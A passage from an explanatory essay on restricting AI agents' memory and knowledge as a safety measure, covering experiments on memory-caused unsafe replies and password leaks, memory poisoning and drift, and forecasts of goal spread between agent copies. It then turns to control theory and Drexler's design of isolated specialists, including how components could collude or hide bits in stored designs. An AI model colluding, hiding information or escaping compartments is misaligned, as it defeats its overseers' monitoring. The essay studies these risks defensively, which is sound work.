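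A new session therefore resets much less than a restart in Drexler's sense, which would also restore the notes and the project to their earlier state. Colleagues usually share a project's CLAUDE.md along with its code, so a sentence that one person adds can affect everyone's agent. But both kinds of file are ordinary text, so deleting them removes what they contained unless a copy exists elsewhere.

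The agent can also lose information in the middle of a session. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025), a post on a personal blog, explains that when a conversation grows too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary, which may omit a detail the user still needs. The agent then reloads its notes from disk, so an old note can survive even when something the user said more recently is lost.

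### Work that memory saves

Some of what an agent remembers it could work out again. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls stored information *work-reducing* if it lowers the least work a system needs to reach the same result. The saving is

Δ = w(without) − w(with),

where w is the least work needed with everything else held equal. Sunehag uses the term only when both quantities are finite. If the system can't reach the result at all without the stored information, forgetting does more than raise the cost.

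Suppose a system receives one binary digit a day and has to say whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. If it remembers yesterday's answer, it reads the new digit and updates the answer, which takes 2 steps. If it restarts each day, it has to read the whole record again, which takes n + 1 steps on day n. Over N days, the totals are

2N steps with memory and N(N + 3)/2 steps with restarts.

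Over 100 days, the system that keeps its memory takes 200 steps, while the one that restarts takes 5,150. Both give the same answers, so forgetting has only increased the number of steps. With a limit of 50 steps a day, however, the system that restarts would fail from day 50 onwards.

The example assumes that somebody keeps the record and supplies it every day. If the system received only the new digit, it could not recover the earlier ones however hard it worked, and if those came from tosses of a fair coin, its answer would be right half the time. An agent's notes also mix information it can recover by itself with information it can't. If it forgets how to build a program, it can usually find out from the project's files, but someone has to tell it again that a user dislikes long emails.

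Memory can also save work by making each attempt more likely to succeed. Sunehag compares two versions of a system, one that succeeds in 10% of independent attempts and one that succeeds in 40%. The first needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the second needs 5. If the only difference between them were a set of notes, erasing the notes would more than quadruple the number of attempts needed, but an operator with enough computing power could still finish the job.

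Another of Sunehag's results points to a difficulty in combining restarts with distillation. It concerns a system that restarts from the same checkpoint before each question, has limited time to answer, and can't consult a table of the answers elsewhere. Sunehag shows that for certain tables of T yes-or-no answers, such a system needs a checkpoint of at least about T/2 bits to answer every question, even though a short program with plenty of time can generate the whole table. For a million answers, the minimum is about 62.5 kilobytes, while the program hardly gets longer as the table grows. A system that can't keep what it works out may therefore need to have the results in its checkpoint from the start.

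Whether a note is worth keeping depends on how often the agent will use it. If it costs C to prepare and κ per task to maintain, and saves Δ per task, it pays for itself after H tasks once

H(Δ − κ) > C.

If a set of notes takes 50 minutes to prepare and one minute per task to maintain, and saves six minutes per task, it starts to save time overall with the eleventh task. This leaves out the time lost to mistakes that the notes cause. If that loss averages five minutes per task, the notes never make up for the time spent preparing them.

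All of this is theory, and it doesn't show how much memory saves in actual products. It also doesn't show which side of the inequality a given agent's notes fall on, since that depends on how often the notes do harm.

### Harm from harmless records

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) measured some of that harm in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They note that earlier evaluations of agent memory mostly measured its usefulness, and that safety tests usually examined a single task, often with an attacker involved. They asked whether an agent becomes less safe over many ordinary tasks without an attacker.

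Counting unsafe replies over time doesn't answer this. The researchers ran an email agent, with and without memory, on 1,867 messages from a mailbox at Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Unsafe replies accumulated in both cases, but the messages were also becoming more sensitive as the collapse approached.

So they kept the test messages fixed and changed only the memory. They loaded an agent with the first 200 interactions from a stream of office work, gave it 40 test messages without letting it store them, then did the same with the first 400, and so on. The agent also answered each message with no memory. They attributed an unsafe reply to memory only if the reply without memory was safe and they could trace the unsafe content to a stored item. A language model judged which replies were unsafe, and it agreed with human judges about 91% of the time.

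They tested eight memory designs on invented records from a medical practice and a university registrar, and on Enron mail. On the invented records, designs that search the agent's whole history reached rates of roughly 30–50% as the records accumulated. The rate for a design that favours recent items stayed flat, often at 10–20%. Rates were lower on the Enron mail, but the designs ranked in the same order. Shuffling the records didn't remove the upward trend, so what the agent had stored mattered more than the order it arrived in.

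These rates are far higher than a user would see, because the researchers picked messages on which at least one design had failed in a trial run. The rates on randomly chosen messages were lower but also rose.

Many of the failures came from combining pieces of information that were harmless separately. In one example, an agent had handled two authorised emails about severance pay, one for an employee who would receive £15,000 and one for an employee who would receive £25,000. It stored the summary that European staff receive £15,000–£25,000. When a third employee asked what to expect, it promised £20,000, a figure that appears in neither email. In another example, the agent used an old postcode from its memory even though the message it was answering corrected it.

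Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work directly on a user's computer, using two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. In each of 20 tests, the agent had its own note about a routine job, and following the note carelessly would expose a password. The researchers then added up to 20,000 tokens of harmless records of other work. The agents exposed passwords more often as the records grew in all seven combinations of model and platform tested, and no agent ever pointed out the problem. GPT-5.4's exposure rate levelled off at 10% on OpenClaw but reached 30% on SecLaw.

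With 20 tests, those two figures represent two failures and six, so the exact rates mean little. The consistent direction of the results is better evidence. The researchers suggest that a longer memory draws the model's attention away from its safety instructions, and that routine talk of configurations and services makes passwords seem like ordinary material. The added records made the memory longer and were also full of such talk, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

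### Errors that come back

A mistake in a conversation ends with that conversation unless the agent saves it to memory. *DriftGuard* describes how a wrong instruction or planted record in an agent's memory can resurface in one harmless task after another. Filters that check the user's message and the agent's reply mostly miss this problem because its cause is in the agent's memory.

*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often agents' use of tools got worse in a particular way when they were given either neutral or biased memories. The rate was 5–12% with neutral memories and 38–83% with biased ones, depending on the model and on how the memories reached it. All the models were affected, even when only a small fraction of the memories they retrieved was biased.

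The low rates for neutral memories are compatible with the finding that harmless records make agents less safe, because the two experiments measured different failures. In the second experiment, the agent already had a risky note, and the harmless records made it more likely to follow that note. Together, the experiments suggest that the worst case is a bad entry in a large memory, where it is also hardest to find.

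Errors can also develop without any single bad entry. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In semantic drift, repeated summarising changes the meaning of a record, so that "prefers short emails" might become "does not want details". In procedural drift, an agent adopts a clumsy workaround as its standard method and stops looking for a better one. In goal drift, biases in its memory gradually pull it away from its original instructions. This classification doesn't show how common each kind is.

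### Projected risks of continual learning

Continual learning means that a system keeps acquiring knowledge and skills while in use. Keeping notes is a limited form of this. In a stronger form, the model's weights change as it works, so each customer's copy could move steadily away from the version its developers tested. Some AI safety researchers expect this to cause problems that the experiments above don't cover. The claims below are forecasts, though parts of them have some experimental support.

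One forecast is that testing before release will become less informative. An agent with months of experience in one company may behave differently from the fresh copy that passed the tests, and developers can't easily fake such a long history realistically. They could instead test copies of the deployed agent at regular intervals, but this would be expensive.

Data filtering will also protect less if agents learn permanently from their work. Retraining a filtered model on the missing subject takes a lot of material, which one attacker may struggle to collect. An agent that keeps learning might take in the same material a little at a time, from many users or from a single patient user. A filter would then have to catch each piece as it arrives, whereas a company that offers fine-tuning can inspect a customer's whole dataset at once.

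The third concerns goals. An agent that learns on the job is in effect rewarded for whatever works in that job, which in sales may include manipulation. If the agent reconsiders its aims during a task, it could store its conclusions and act on them later, whereas a model without memory would lose them. If copies share a memory, others could pick up the conclusions too. Goals that include influencing later copies would be more likely to spread, since an agent that holds them has a reason to pass them on.

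This last forecast depends on how well operators can keep agents apart. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the August 2026 report by the evaluation group METR, which found that supposedly isolated agents had shared information during an OpenAI evaluation in July. Goals may not spread as readily as information, because a useful fact helps any agent that reads it, but an agent has to be disposed to adopt a goal.

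The same researchers expect most of these risks to be much smaller if the memory is text and limited in size, because people or software can then read and delete what the agent has learned. The researchers also see possible benefits. Overseers could check the memory as well as the agent's actions, and developers could correct bad behaviour soon after it appears.

### Keeping part of the memory

Developers can limit an agent's memory without erasing it after every task. The best evidence supports keeping only recent items, as in the design whose rate stayed flat in the experiment by Al-Tawaha and colleagues. That design still failed on some messages that the agent without memory handled safely. The eight designs also differ in more than how far back their memory goes. This one stores records word for word, while some of the worst rely on summaries. The comparison measured only safety, so it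 doesn't show how much less useful work the agent does when it forgets older records.

Shortening a model's context window, the most text it can read at once, has a similar effect within a task. Anthropic advises users to keep each CLAUDE.md file under 200 lines, because the agent follows longer ones less reliably. A short window makes it harder to combine many facts at once, but it does little to protect a short secret. A window of 8,000 tokens holds about 6,000 words, and the sex, birth date and home town that may identify a patient fit on one line. An agent that can write files can also work through a large body of material in pieces, storing what it finds as it goes.

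Expiry dates would have prevented the mistake with the postcode if the old address had expired first. They also limit how long a planted record can do harm, unless the agent copies it into a newer note before it expires. There is little direct evidence. One of the eight designs, MemoryBank, includes a policy for forgetting, but the experiment didn't test that policy separately from the rest of the design.

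There is also an economic argument for expiry. Sunehag considers a stored item that saves one unit of work at tasks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. After 1,000 tasks it has saved 10 units. If keeping it takes 0.02 units of work per task, that has taken 20 units. Deleting such an item is worthwhile even if keeping it poses no safety risk, but nobody knows in advance which items will follow this pattern.

Keeping a separate memory for each task addresses a different failure, in which information from one task ends up in another. If a medical assistant keeps one memory per patient, it can't put one patient's history into a reply to another. Separate memories would have prevented one class of the leaks in the office experiments, but they wouldn't have helped with the passwords, because the risky note there belonged to the task the agent was doing. Claude Code offers a partial version of this separation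 by loading some instructions only when the agent works on matching files. Anthropic recommends this mainly to save space and reduce distraction, and the agent can still open the other files.

Separation also makes a task harder when it needs information from both sides. In one of Sunehag's examples, two programs hold one binary digit each and have to report whether the digits differ. A single program that holds both digits needs 5 operations. Two programs need 13 if they remember which of them reports, and 18 if they don't. If they can't communicate, they can't do the task reliably.

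Finally, people can review what an agent keeps. Claude Code has an audit command that looks for outdated or conflicting instructions and proposes changes, which it makes only if the user agrees. Before loading a shared project's instructions from outside the project folder, it lists the files and asks for approval. These features give users a chance to catch a bad note, but the documentation has no figures on how often they do. Users can miss bad notes when reviewing them, since the severance summary and the notes that exposed passwords would have looked reasonable to a busy reader.

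Software can narrow down what needs checking. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines a message and the memories retrieved for it before the agent replies. It caught 97% of upcoming failures in the medical office and 98% at the registrar, but judging by its combined scores, roughly half of its warnings were false alarms. After a warning, the system can drop the suspect items, ask for verification, or answer with no memory at all, which amounts to a restart for a single reply. Since a false alarm leads only to some extra work or a less informed answer, operators could tolerate many of them.

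None of this carries over easily to an agent that stores what it learns in its weights. Nobody can read the weights to find the entry that caused a failure, or attach an expiry date to a weight that thousands of lessons have adjusted. To be sure of removing one bad lesson, an operator may have to restore a checkpoint saved before the agent learned it, and lose everything useful the agent has learned since.

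## How lack of information limits an agent's power

Developers have reason to accept the drawbacks of limiting a system's knowledge only if knowing less also makes the system less able to do harm. That depends on how much of an agent's power comes from what it knows. Power here means the ability to bring about chosen outcomes across many situations. Someone who can open one particular safe has a little power, and someone who can open any safe has more. An earthquake has no power in this sense, however much it destroys, because it doesn't choose the result.

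### The argument from ignorance to weak agency

In Drexler's account, a dangerous agent acquires broad knowledge of the world, then long-range goals, then plans, and then effective means of carrying them out. If each depends on the ones before it, developers who withhold the knowledge also weaken the other three. For example, a system can't aim to shut down a country's electricity grid unless it has some representation of a grid. To plan the shutdown, it has to know who runs the grid and which computers control the switches. To carry out the plan, it needs working details, such as what software those computers run.

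An agent's plans and means depend strongly on information. Its goals depend on it less strongly, since a goal can take very few bits to state. An ignorant system can therefore have a long-range goal, but it has no basis for choosing between actions. A system that aims to copy itself behaves no differently from one that aims to avoid being copied if neither knows what its actions do.

Drexler treats agency as a matter of degree. He writes that reasoning from a goal to the steps that achieve it covers a continuum, from designing a circuit to planning a strategy, and he leaves open where dangerous agency begins. Removing knowledge may therefore narrow the outcomes a system can bring about without there being a definite point at which it becomes a harmless tool.

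Some theoretical results support the argument in the case of agents with broad abilities. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, a set of conference slides, lists conditions under which an agent must have learned a model of the world. One is that it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its surroundings. Another is that it comes close enough to the best possible performance on a sufficiently varied set of simple tasks. So an agent without such a model can't be competent in all those situations. It could still be competent in one of them, which may be enough to do harm. An agent that starts without a model may also learn one as it goes.

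### Touchette and Lloyd's theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), proved a limit on what a controller can achieve with a given amount of information. Let X be the state of some system before the controller acts, C the controller's action, and X′ the state afterwards. The entropy of X,

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ 1/p(x),

is the uncertainty about the state in bits. A controller that steers a system towards a narrow range of outcomes lowers this uncertainty by ΔH = H(X) − H(X′).

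*Open-loop* control ignores the current state, as a handbrake does. *Closed-loop* control, or feedback, responds to it, as a thermostat does. The *mutual information* between the state and the action,

I(X; C) = H(X) − H(X | C),

is the number of bits someone could learn about the state by seeing only which action the controller chose. For open-loop control it is zero. The theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C),

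where ΔH_open is the largest reduction that any action can achieve without feedback.

For example, suppose a counter is on one of eight squares, numbered 0 to 7 and arranged in a ring. All eight are equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The controller can move the counter forward by any number of squares from 0 to 7, and the target is square 0. If the controller can't observe the counter, all eight squares are still equally likely after any move. ΔH_open is therefore zero, and any reduction in entropy has to come from information about the counter's position.

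| What the controller observes | I(X; C) | Entropy after the move | Chance of reaching square 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 3 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Which half of the ring the counter is in | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 in 4 |
| Which pair of neighbouring squares it is in | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 in 2 |
| The exact square | 3 bits | 0 bits | Certain |

In the second row, the controller leaves the counter alone if it is on squares 0–3 and moves it by four if it is on squares 4–7, so the counter always ends on one of squares 0–3. If the sensor reports the wrong half 10% of the time, it supplies only 0.53 bits, and the reduction in entropy also falls to 0.53 bits.

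The proof in Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* shows why the limit holds. A controller groups together all the states that lead it to the same action. Within each group it acts blindly, so it can remove at most ΔH_open bits of the remaining uncertainty. Any further reduction has to come from sorting the states into groups, which supplies I(X; C) bits.

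Only information that affects the action counts in the theorem. If a controller sees the exact square but can move the counter only by zero or four, it can use no more than one bit of what it sees. Restricting a system's actions can therefore lower the same term as restricting its information does.

Information also loses value when the state keeps changing unpredictably. Touchette and Lloyd applied their theorem to chaotic systems, in which small differences grow at every step. If the uncertainty doubles at each step, a controller needs at least one new bit per step to stop it from growing. After ten steps without an observation, the uncertainty is 1,024 times as large. In one of their simulations, feedback held a chaotic system near a target for 100 steps, and the instability returned as soon as they switched the feedback off. An agent that has learned about the world only from old documents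 has a similar problem with anything that changes quickly.

### Large effects without information

The theorem limits an agent only to the extent that ΔH_open is small. If the controller can also tip the board so that the counter slides to square 0 from any square, it can remove all three bits of uncertainty without any information about the counter. ΔH_open is then 3 bits, equal to the original entropy, so the inequality no longer restricts the controller. Touchette and Lloyd point out that an action needs no information if it sends many states to the same state.

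Many destructive actions also require little knowledge of what they affect. Someone can stop every machine in a building by cutting off the electricity, without knowing which ones were running, or wipe a disk without reading it. Wiping the disk is also irreversible if the data have no backup. Limiting what an agent knows therefore protects less against crude destruction than against precise manipulation. A controller that can only tip the board has little power in the sense used here, because it can't choose square 5 instead of square 0, but it can still cause a disaster if square 0 is one.

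Some actions of this kind do leave the agent a choice. A person who presses the button for the fifth floor in a lift gets there without knowing where the lift started, because the lift's sensors supply that information. An agent that can give orders to people, companies or software can use their information in the same way, so developers who assess its power have to include that information too.

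The person in the lift still has to know what the button does. The theorem assumes this, since I(X; C) measures only information about the current state. Suppose the eight possible moves are assigned at random to eight unlabelled buttons. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so learning the correct labels takes 15.3 bits of information. Without them, the controller reaches square 0 one time in eight, even if it sees exactly where the counter is. Withholding knowledge of how the world works can therefore make knowledge of its current state useless. But if the controller can press buttons and watch the counter move, it will know all the labels after at most seven presses.

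The theorem is also narrower than the word "power" suggests. Entropy measures only how spread out the outcomes are, so a counter that always ends on square 5 has the same entropy as one that always ends on the target. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) describes the theorem as a limit on a one-step action and notes that later researchers extended the analysis to a more general class of costs.

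### How much a single bit can add

The counter example suggests that each additional bit of information gives an agent at most one more bit of control. AI alignment researchers have asked whether this limit holds in general for chosen outcomes. To measure this kind of power, they imagine giving an agent a randomly selected goal and letting it act. The agent's score is the number of bits someone could learn about the goal from the outcome alone. An agent that can reliably produce any of 1,024 outcomes scores 10 bits, and one whose actions make no difference scores zero.

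The answer turned out to be no. Suppose that a 50-bit random password protects a file of a million bits. If the agent supplies the right password, it can write anything it likes to the file. Otherwise the file stays blank. An agent that doesn't know the password guesses it with a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, so its score is about

1,000,000 × 2⁻⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000000001 bits.

An agent that knows the password scores a million, so fifty bits of information have added almost a million bits of power. If the password were a single bit, a guess would succeed half the time, but learning the password would still raise the average score from about 500,000 to a million. With a larger file, the same bit would add even more, so there is no fixed limit on how much power one bit of information can add.

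This is compatible with the theorem. Touchette and Lloyd's longer paper defines ΔH_open as the best a blind action can do from *any* starting probabilities, including those that make the agent's first guess certain to be right. In that case a blind action can determine the whole file, so the million bits already count towards ΔH_open. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a small leak will have a small effect.

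The content of a leak thus matters more than its size to developers who want to limit an agent's power. A random password is at least easy to withhold, since nothing else in the training data reveals it. It also gives an agent power only over an existing system, and only if the agent can enter the password there. Keeping the agent disconnected from that system protects the system even after the password leaks.

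### Luuk's model of competence

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, compares restrictions on knowledge with restrictions on intelligence and on control. The model writes an agent's competence as

IKC + KC + C,

where each letter is a score between 0 and 1. Control (C) covers the actions an agent can carry out with its current permissions and tools. Knowledge (K) covers the relevant facts it can read without doing experiments or gaining new permissions. Intelligence (I) is skill at proposing hypotheses that turn out to be right, given the same knowledge. IKC represents the discovery of new ways to act, KC the use of known procedures, and C the effects an agent can have without much understanding. Luuk's example of the last is a leader of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state.

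If all three scores are 1, the sum is 3. It falls to 2 without intelligence, 1 without knowledge and 0 without control. These numbers are not measurements, and Luuk calls the formula an accounting device, not a calibrated law. Control matters most in the formula because it appears in every term. The term containing only control is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's result that blind actions can have large effects.

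Luuk argues that intelligence should be multiplied by knowledge, because even Archimedes could not have discovered relativity without algebraic notation, calculus and detailed observations of the planets. The example mixes two kinds of missing knowledge. Thought alone could not have supplied the observations, but a much more capable mind might have invented the notation and calculus.

Luuk also simulated agents that test hypotheses one at a time. There are 100 real hypotheses, and an agent can test some of them only after confirming others. Most scenarios add hypotheses that never lead to progress. At each step, the agent picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random, so β represents intelligence. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses that many others depend on require official approval, which makes testing them take 20 times as long in the digital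 case and 5 times as long in the physical one. The last two columns show the average time, over 100 runs, until an agent has made all the progress it can.

| Scenario | Known at the start | Useless hypotheses per real one | Time per test | Approvals | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22.0 | 12.2 |
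| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 1 | 0 | 97.8 | 13.1 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90.3 | 10.5 |
| Digital with approvals | 10% | 9 | 1 | 10 | 146 | 51.5 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 100 | 0 | 8,753 | 979 |
| Physical with approvals | 10% | 9 | 100 | 10 | 10,093 | 1,846 |

With these two values of β, the superintelligent agent can find the next useful hypothesis at most 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as fast as the ordinary agent. The largest advantage in the simulations was 8.9. In the digital case, approvals made the superintelligent agent 4.9 times slower but the ordinary one only 1.6 times slower, because the ordinary agent was already spending most of its time on useless tests. Slow tests had the largest effect. The superintelligent agent took about as long as ten tests in both the digital and the physical case, but each physical test took 100 times as long.

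Luuk's results don't show that withholding initial knowledge is effective. Luuk concludes that it is, since the scenarios with little initial knowledge take longer even for superintelligent agents. But in the digital scenario without approvals, the superintelligent agent started with 10% of the knowledge and finished sooner than in either scenario where it started with 70%. The other low-knowledge scenarios took longer, but they also had approvals, slow tests or both. No two of the six scenarios differ only in initial knowledge. Between the second and third rows, for instance, the share of useless hypotheses also rises, and the hypotheses affect one another's value more strongly.

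An additional test compared agents with 10% and 70% initial knowledge while holding the other settings fixed. Luuk reports that the agents with less knowledge took longer, and that the agents also ended at different levels of progress. The longer times are what one would expect, but Luuk gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Time to finish may not be the best measure of ignorance. A run ends when the agent has no real hypothesis left that it can test, and agents confirmed only about 9–12 new ones on average in every scenario. An agent that began with 10 would therefore stop at about 20, while one that began with 70 would stop at about 80. The less informed agent can finish quickly and still know far less. But the simulation exaggerates such dead ends, because a failed test can permanently block everything that depends on it.

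The model's more serious omission, which Luuk acknowledges, is knowledge that an agent gains by reasoning alone. In the simulation, every new fact requires a test, so the results don't show how far a capable system could fill the gaps by inference. Luuk replies that in the physical sciences a prediction becomes knowledge only once an experiment confirms it, and gives the example of the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

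### Agents that look for what they lack

A capable agent may not stay ignorant, because it has a reason to look for the information it lacks. In the example with the counter, suppose that reaching square 0 is worth £80. Acting blindly is then worth £10 on average, knowing which half the counter is in raises this to £20, and knowing the exact square raises it to £80. An agent that maximises its expected winnings should therefore pay up to £10 for the one-bit hint and up to £70 for the exact position. Free information can't lower the agent's average winnings if the agent uses it well, since it could always ignore what it learned.

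The same reasoning applies to most goals, so finding things out is a common subgoal. Even goals that seem to have nothing to do with the world can lead an agent to seek information about it. Drexler recalls Minsky remarking that a machine trying to play perfect chess might adopt the subgoal of turning the resources of the universe into computers. The machine needs no facts about the world to play chess, but it would need a great many to build those computers.

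An agent with a reason to find something out still needs a channel through which answers can reach it, such as a network, a person who will reply to questions, or equipment for experiments. If a theorem prover can only read formulas and write proofs, nothing it does during a task will bring back information about the outside world unless the people reading its proofs respond. An agent also needs some reason to think there is something to find.

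Network access is the most direct way around limits on an agent's knowledge. Luuk's definition of knowledge includes anything an agent can read with its initial permissions, so an agent with a web browser counts as knowing what is on the web from the start. If the agent breaks into a private database, Luuk counts the break-in as an increase in control, which then increases the agent's knowledge. Luuk recommends limiting what agents can retrieve, dividing information into compartments, isolating agents, and monitoring and slowing their attempts to probe other systems.

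A connection of this kind can also defeat several safeguards at once. Drexler asks which control measures fail independently and which share a cause of failure. Suppose a data filter, a narrow curriculum and a restart policy each fail to keep a fact from the agent one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000. But if they usually fail because somebody has given the agent web access, they tend to fail at the same time, and the combined rate is closer to one in ten.

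An agent can overcome a lack of information by experimenting when experiments are cheap and fast. The roughly ten tests that Luuk's superintelligent agent needed would take a hundredth of a second if each took a millisecond, as it might on a computer, but most of a year if each took a month. Luuk accepts that the case for withholding knowledge is therefore much weaker in purely digital fields, such as finding flaws in software, and recommends requiring independent approval or a physical key for critical actions.

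Slow experiments keep an agent ignorant for longer if it can't run them in parallel. Suppose that one of about a million (2²⁰) recipes works and that a yes-or-no test takes a month. If a test can cover any group of recipes at once, the agent can number the recipes in binary and use one test for each of the 20 digits. No test depends on another's result, so all 20 can run in the same month. If each test can cover only one recipe, the agent may need a million tests. And if the agent must see each result before designing the next experiment, extra laboratories don't help, and 20 experiments take 20 months.

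Drug development has many delays of this last kind. According to Luuk, making a compound takes days to weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Running many trials at once also requires money, materials and permission, which developers and regulators can refuse. Better instruments might make later experiments much faster, though somebody would have to build and check them first. Luuk's simulation leaves out this possibility.

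An agent can also act on a hypothesis without confirming it. This is a reasonable gamble when failures do the agent little harm and go unnoticed, as when a program tries thousands of possible weaknesses in a piece of software, but a poor one when the first failure would alert people to what the agent is attempting. Slow experiments offer the most protection in the second case, because the agent has to wait for the results or risk being discovered.

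## Building useful systems from restricted specialists

Withholding knowledge from a system makes it less useful as well as less dangerous. For example, a system that specializes in fluid flow can shape a water pump's impeller, the spinning part that drives the water, but it can't choose a motor, check that the casing will withstand the pressure or understand a request in English. Drexler expected narrow specialists to solve only parts of problems, so he proposed joining them into larger systems. His precedents include engineering teams and the brain, which has separate areas for sight, hearing and movement. He developed the idea in most detail for engineering, where people already divide design work among specialists.

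### One request through the engineering system

The hospital's manager asks a conversation component, which Drexler calls a "chat-and-sketch-bot", for a pump that raises two litres of water a second from a well 30 metres deep, using 500 watts from solar panels. The component has knowledge of her language, her preferences and the field's vocabulary, and it turns the discussion into annotated diagrams and tables of performance criteria. A specification generator converts these into a formal description of the task that uses physical terms, such as flow, height, power and water temperature, and can omit the hospital's name.

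This request has a flaw. Two litres of water weigh two kilograms, so even a perfect pump would need

2 × 9.81 × 30 ≈ 589 watts.

The specification generator flags the requirements as impossible. An explainer translates the problem into terms the conversation component can present, and the manager settles for one litre a second. Pumping at that rate takes 294 watts, so the pump and motor together must be at least 59% efficient.

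Design generators now propose pumps, while a searcher looks for useful earlier designs in a catalogue. Evaluators send each proposal's shape and operating conditions to a simulator, which returns pressures, flows and stresses. They use these results to score the proposal against the specification. The generators use the scores to improve their proposals, and the cycle repeats until a design passes. The explainer then prepares that design for the manager, and a curator decides whether to add it to the catalogue.

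| Component | What it receives | What it passes on | What developers can withhold from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation component | The user's words and sketches, and explanations of results | Diagrams and tables of criteria | How to design pumps |
| Specification generator | Diagrams and tables | A physical description of the task, and any conflicts in it | The conversation and the user's identity |
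| Design generators and searcher | The specification, earlier designs and scores | Proposed designs | Who wants the pump, and why |
| Evaluators and simulator | Proposed designs and the specification | Scores and simulated behaviour | Everything about the user |
| Curator and catalogue | Designs that passed | Stored designs | The request behind each design |
| Explainer | Designs and conflicts in physical terms | Drawings, tables and explanations | The user's other conversations |

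A specification still reveals something about its origin. If the pump has to run on 60-hertz mains electricity, for example, the customer is probably not in Europe. Drexler also expects real systems to divide the work more finely, with separate specialists for the impeller, casing and motor. Each would then see less of the request, but developers would have more interfaces to check.

Neural networks may learn to exchange lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read a table of flows and pressures. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, suggests training another network to extract a particular kind of information from such messages. If it can recover the customer's country from what the design generators receive, the filter has failed. A better network might still succeed where this one doesn't. Drexler limits the suggestion to messages that nobody has deliberately disguised.

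### The catalogue and its curator

Operators can restart every component after each request, and the system as a whole will still improve, because the catalogue remains. If S₀ stands for the saved states of all the components, xᵢ for the request and Kᵢ for the catalogue after task i, then

yᵢ = run(S₀, xᵢ, Kᵢ₋₁) and Kᵢ = curate(Kᵢ₋₁, yᵢ).

The design yᵢ depends on earlier tasks only through the catalogue. The curator stores a design if it performs well and differs enough from those already in the catalogue. Drexler compares the entries to provisional if-then rules, such as "if a pump must raise this much water to this height, start with this impeller." He also compares the catalogue to memoization, the programming technique of storing a result to avoid computing it again.

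A catalogue of designs is easier to check than the notes that current agents keep. An evaluator can run a stored pump design through the simulator again, but has no such test for a note that staff usually receive a certain amount of severance pay. However, the simulator can reveal only the faults it models. If it doesn't model chemistry, a pump whose seal leaches lead into the water will pass every time, and later designs may reuse the seal.

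Stored designs can also carry information that nobody meant to keep. Suppose a design lists 50 dimensions to a hundredth of a millimetre when a tenth would do. The last digit of each dimension can carry log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or 166 bits per design, enough for about 20 characters of text. Rounding each dimension to a tenth of a millimetre removes that digit and any information hidden in it.

Drexler suggests storing designs in a standard form with variables in place of particular values. The catalogue would hold a formula that gives the impeller's diameter for any flow and height, rather than the design of one impeller. This makes the entry more widely useful and removes the hospital's own figures. The range over which the evaluators tested the formula may still give clues to what the hospital asked for.

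### How safe parts can form an unsafe whole

Drexler concedes that a system could follow this template exactly and still pose unacceptable risks. Testing each specialist separately doesn't rule this out. For example, a component that proposes chemical compounds, another that predicts their effects on the body and a third that designs sprayers all have ordinary uses. Together they might help someone make a weapon, even though none has enough knowledge to do so alone. Testing every combination of specialists quickly becomes impractical as their number grows, since twenty form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups of two or more.

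Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however the components encode their messages. Combining specialists therefore can't supply a fact that is missing from every component and every input, unless the components can infer it together. He also suggests monitoring which services a task uses. A system that organises food production would normally use services for preparing and delivering food, so a monitor could raise an alarm if the system began using one for synthesising nerve poisons. This works only if each service has a recognisable purpose, and it would help less against a plan made entirely of ordinary steps.

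The conversation component is a particular weak point because it has to know something about people. Drexler's design separates it from the components that do the engineering, so it can't itself design a pump that pleases the manager but serves the hospital badly. It can still make a bad pump sound good or leave out a drawback. It also handles everything the user says, and a single free-text comment field in the specification would let it pass any of that to the specialists.

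A coordinator that divides requests into subtasks may need to know even more. Drexler treats dividing requests as one more specialty, which is plausible for pumps. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubts that this works for arbitrary tasks. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), he argues that such a coordinator would need broad knowledge of the world, superhuman planning and perhaps very long episodes to carry out complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the specialists to pursue them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the coordinator out of bounded parts too. In that case, the two would disagree mainly about how much this would reduce performance.

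Components might also cooperate against their users, for example if evaluators passed bad designs that they should have rejected. According to Drexler, such collusion is easier if

- there are few components,
- some can succeed without the others,
- they have similar histories and aims,
- they deal with one another repeatedly and can see what the others do, and
- all of them know that these conditions hold.

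Developers can make collusion harder by using many different generators and critics, letting any one critic expose a bad answer, and restarting all the systems after each task. Drexler adds that a system intelligent enough to infer that similar systems exist should also infer that different ones exist, that some of them act as critics, and that colluding would be risky.

This is a good argument when the components are different. In his 2015 scheme, however, every specialist begins as a copy of the same distilled learner. Subliminal learning is strongest between models with a common starting point, so developers would do better to distil several learners independently. They would also have to ensure that the components are separate, unlike the agents in OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026.

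### Broad knowledge with a narrow task

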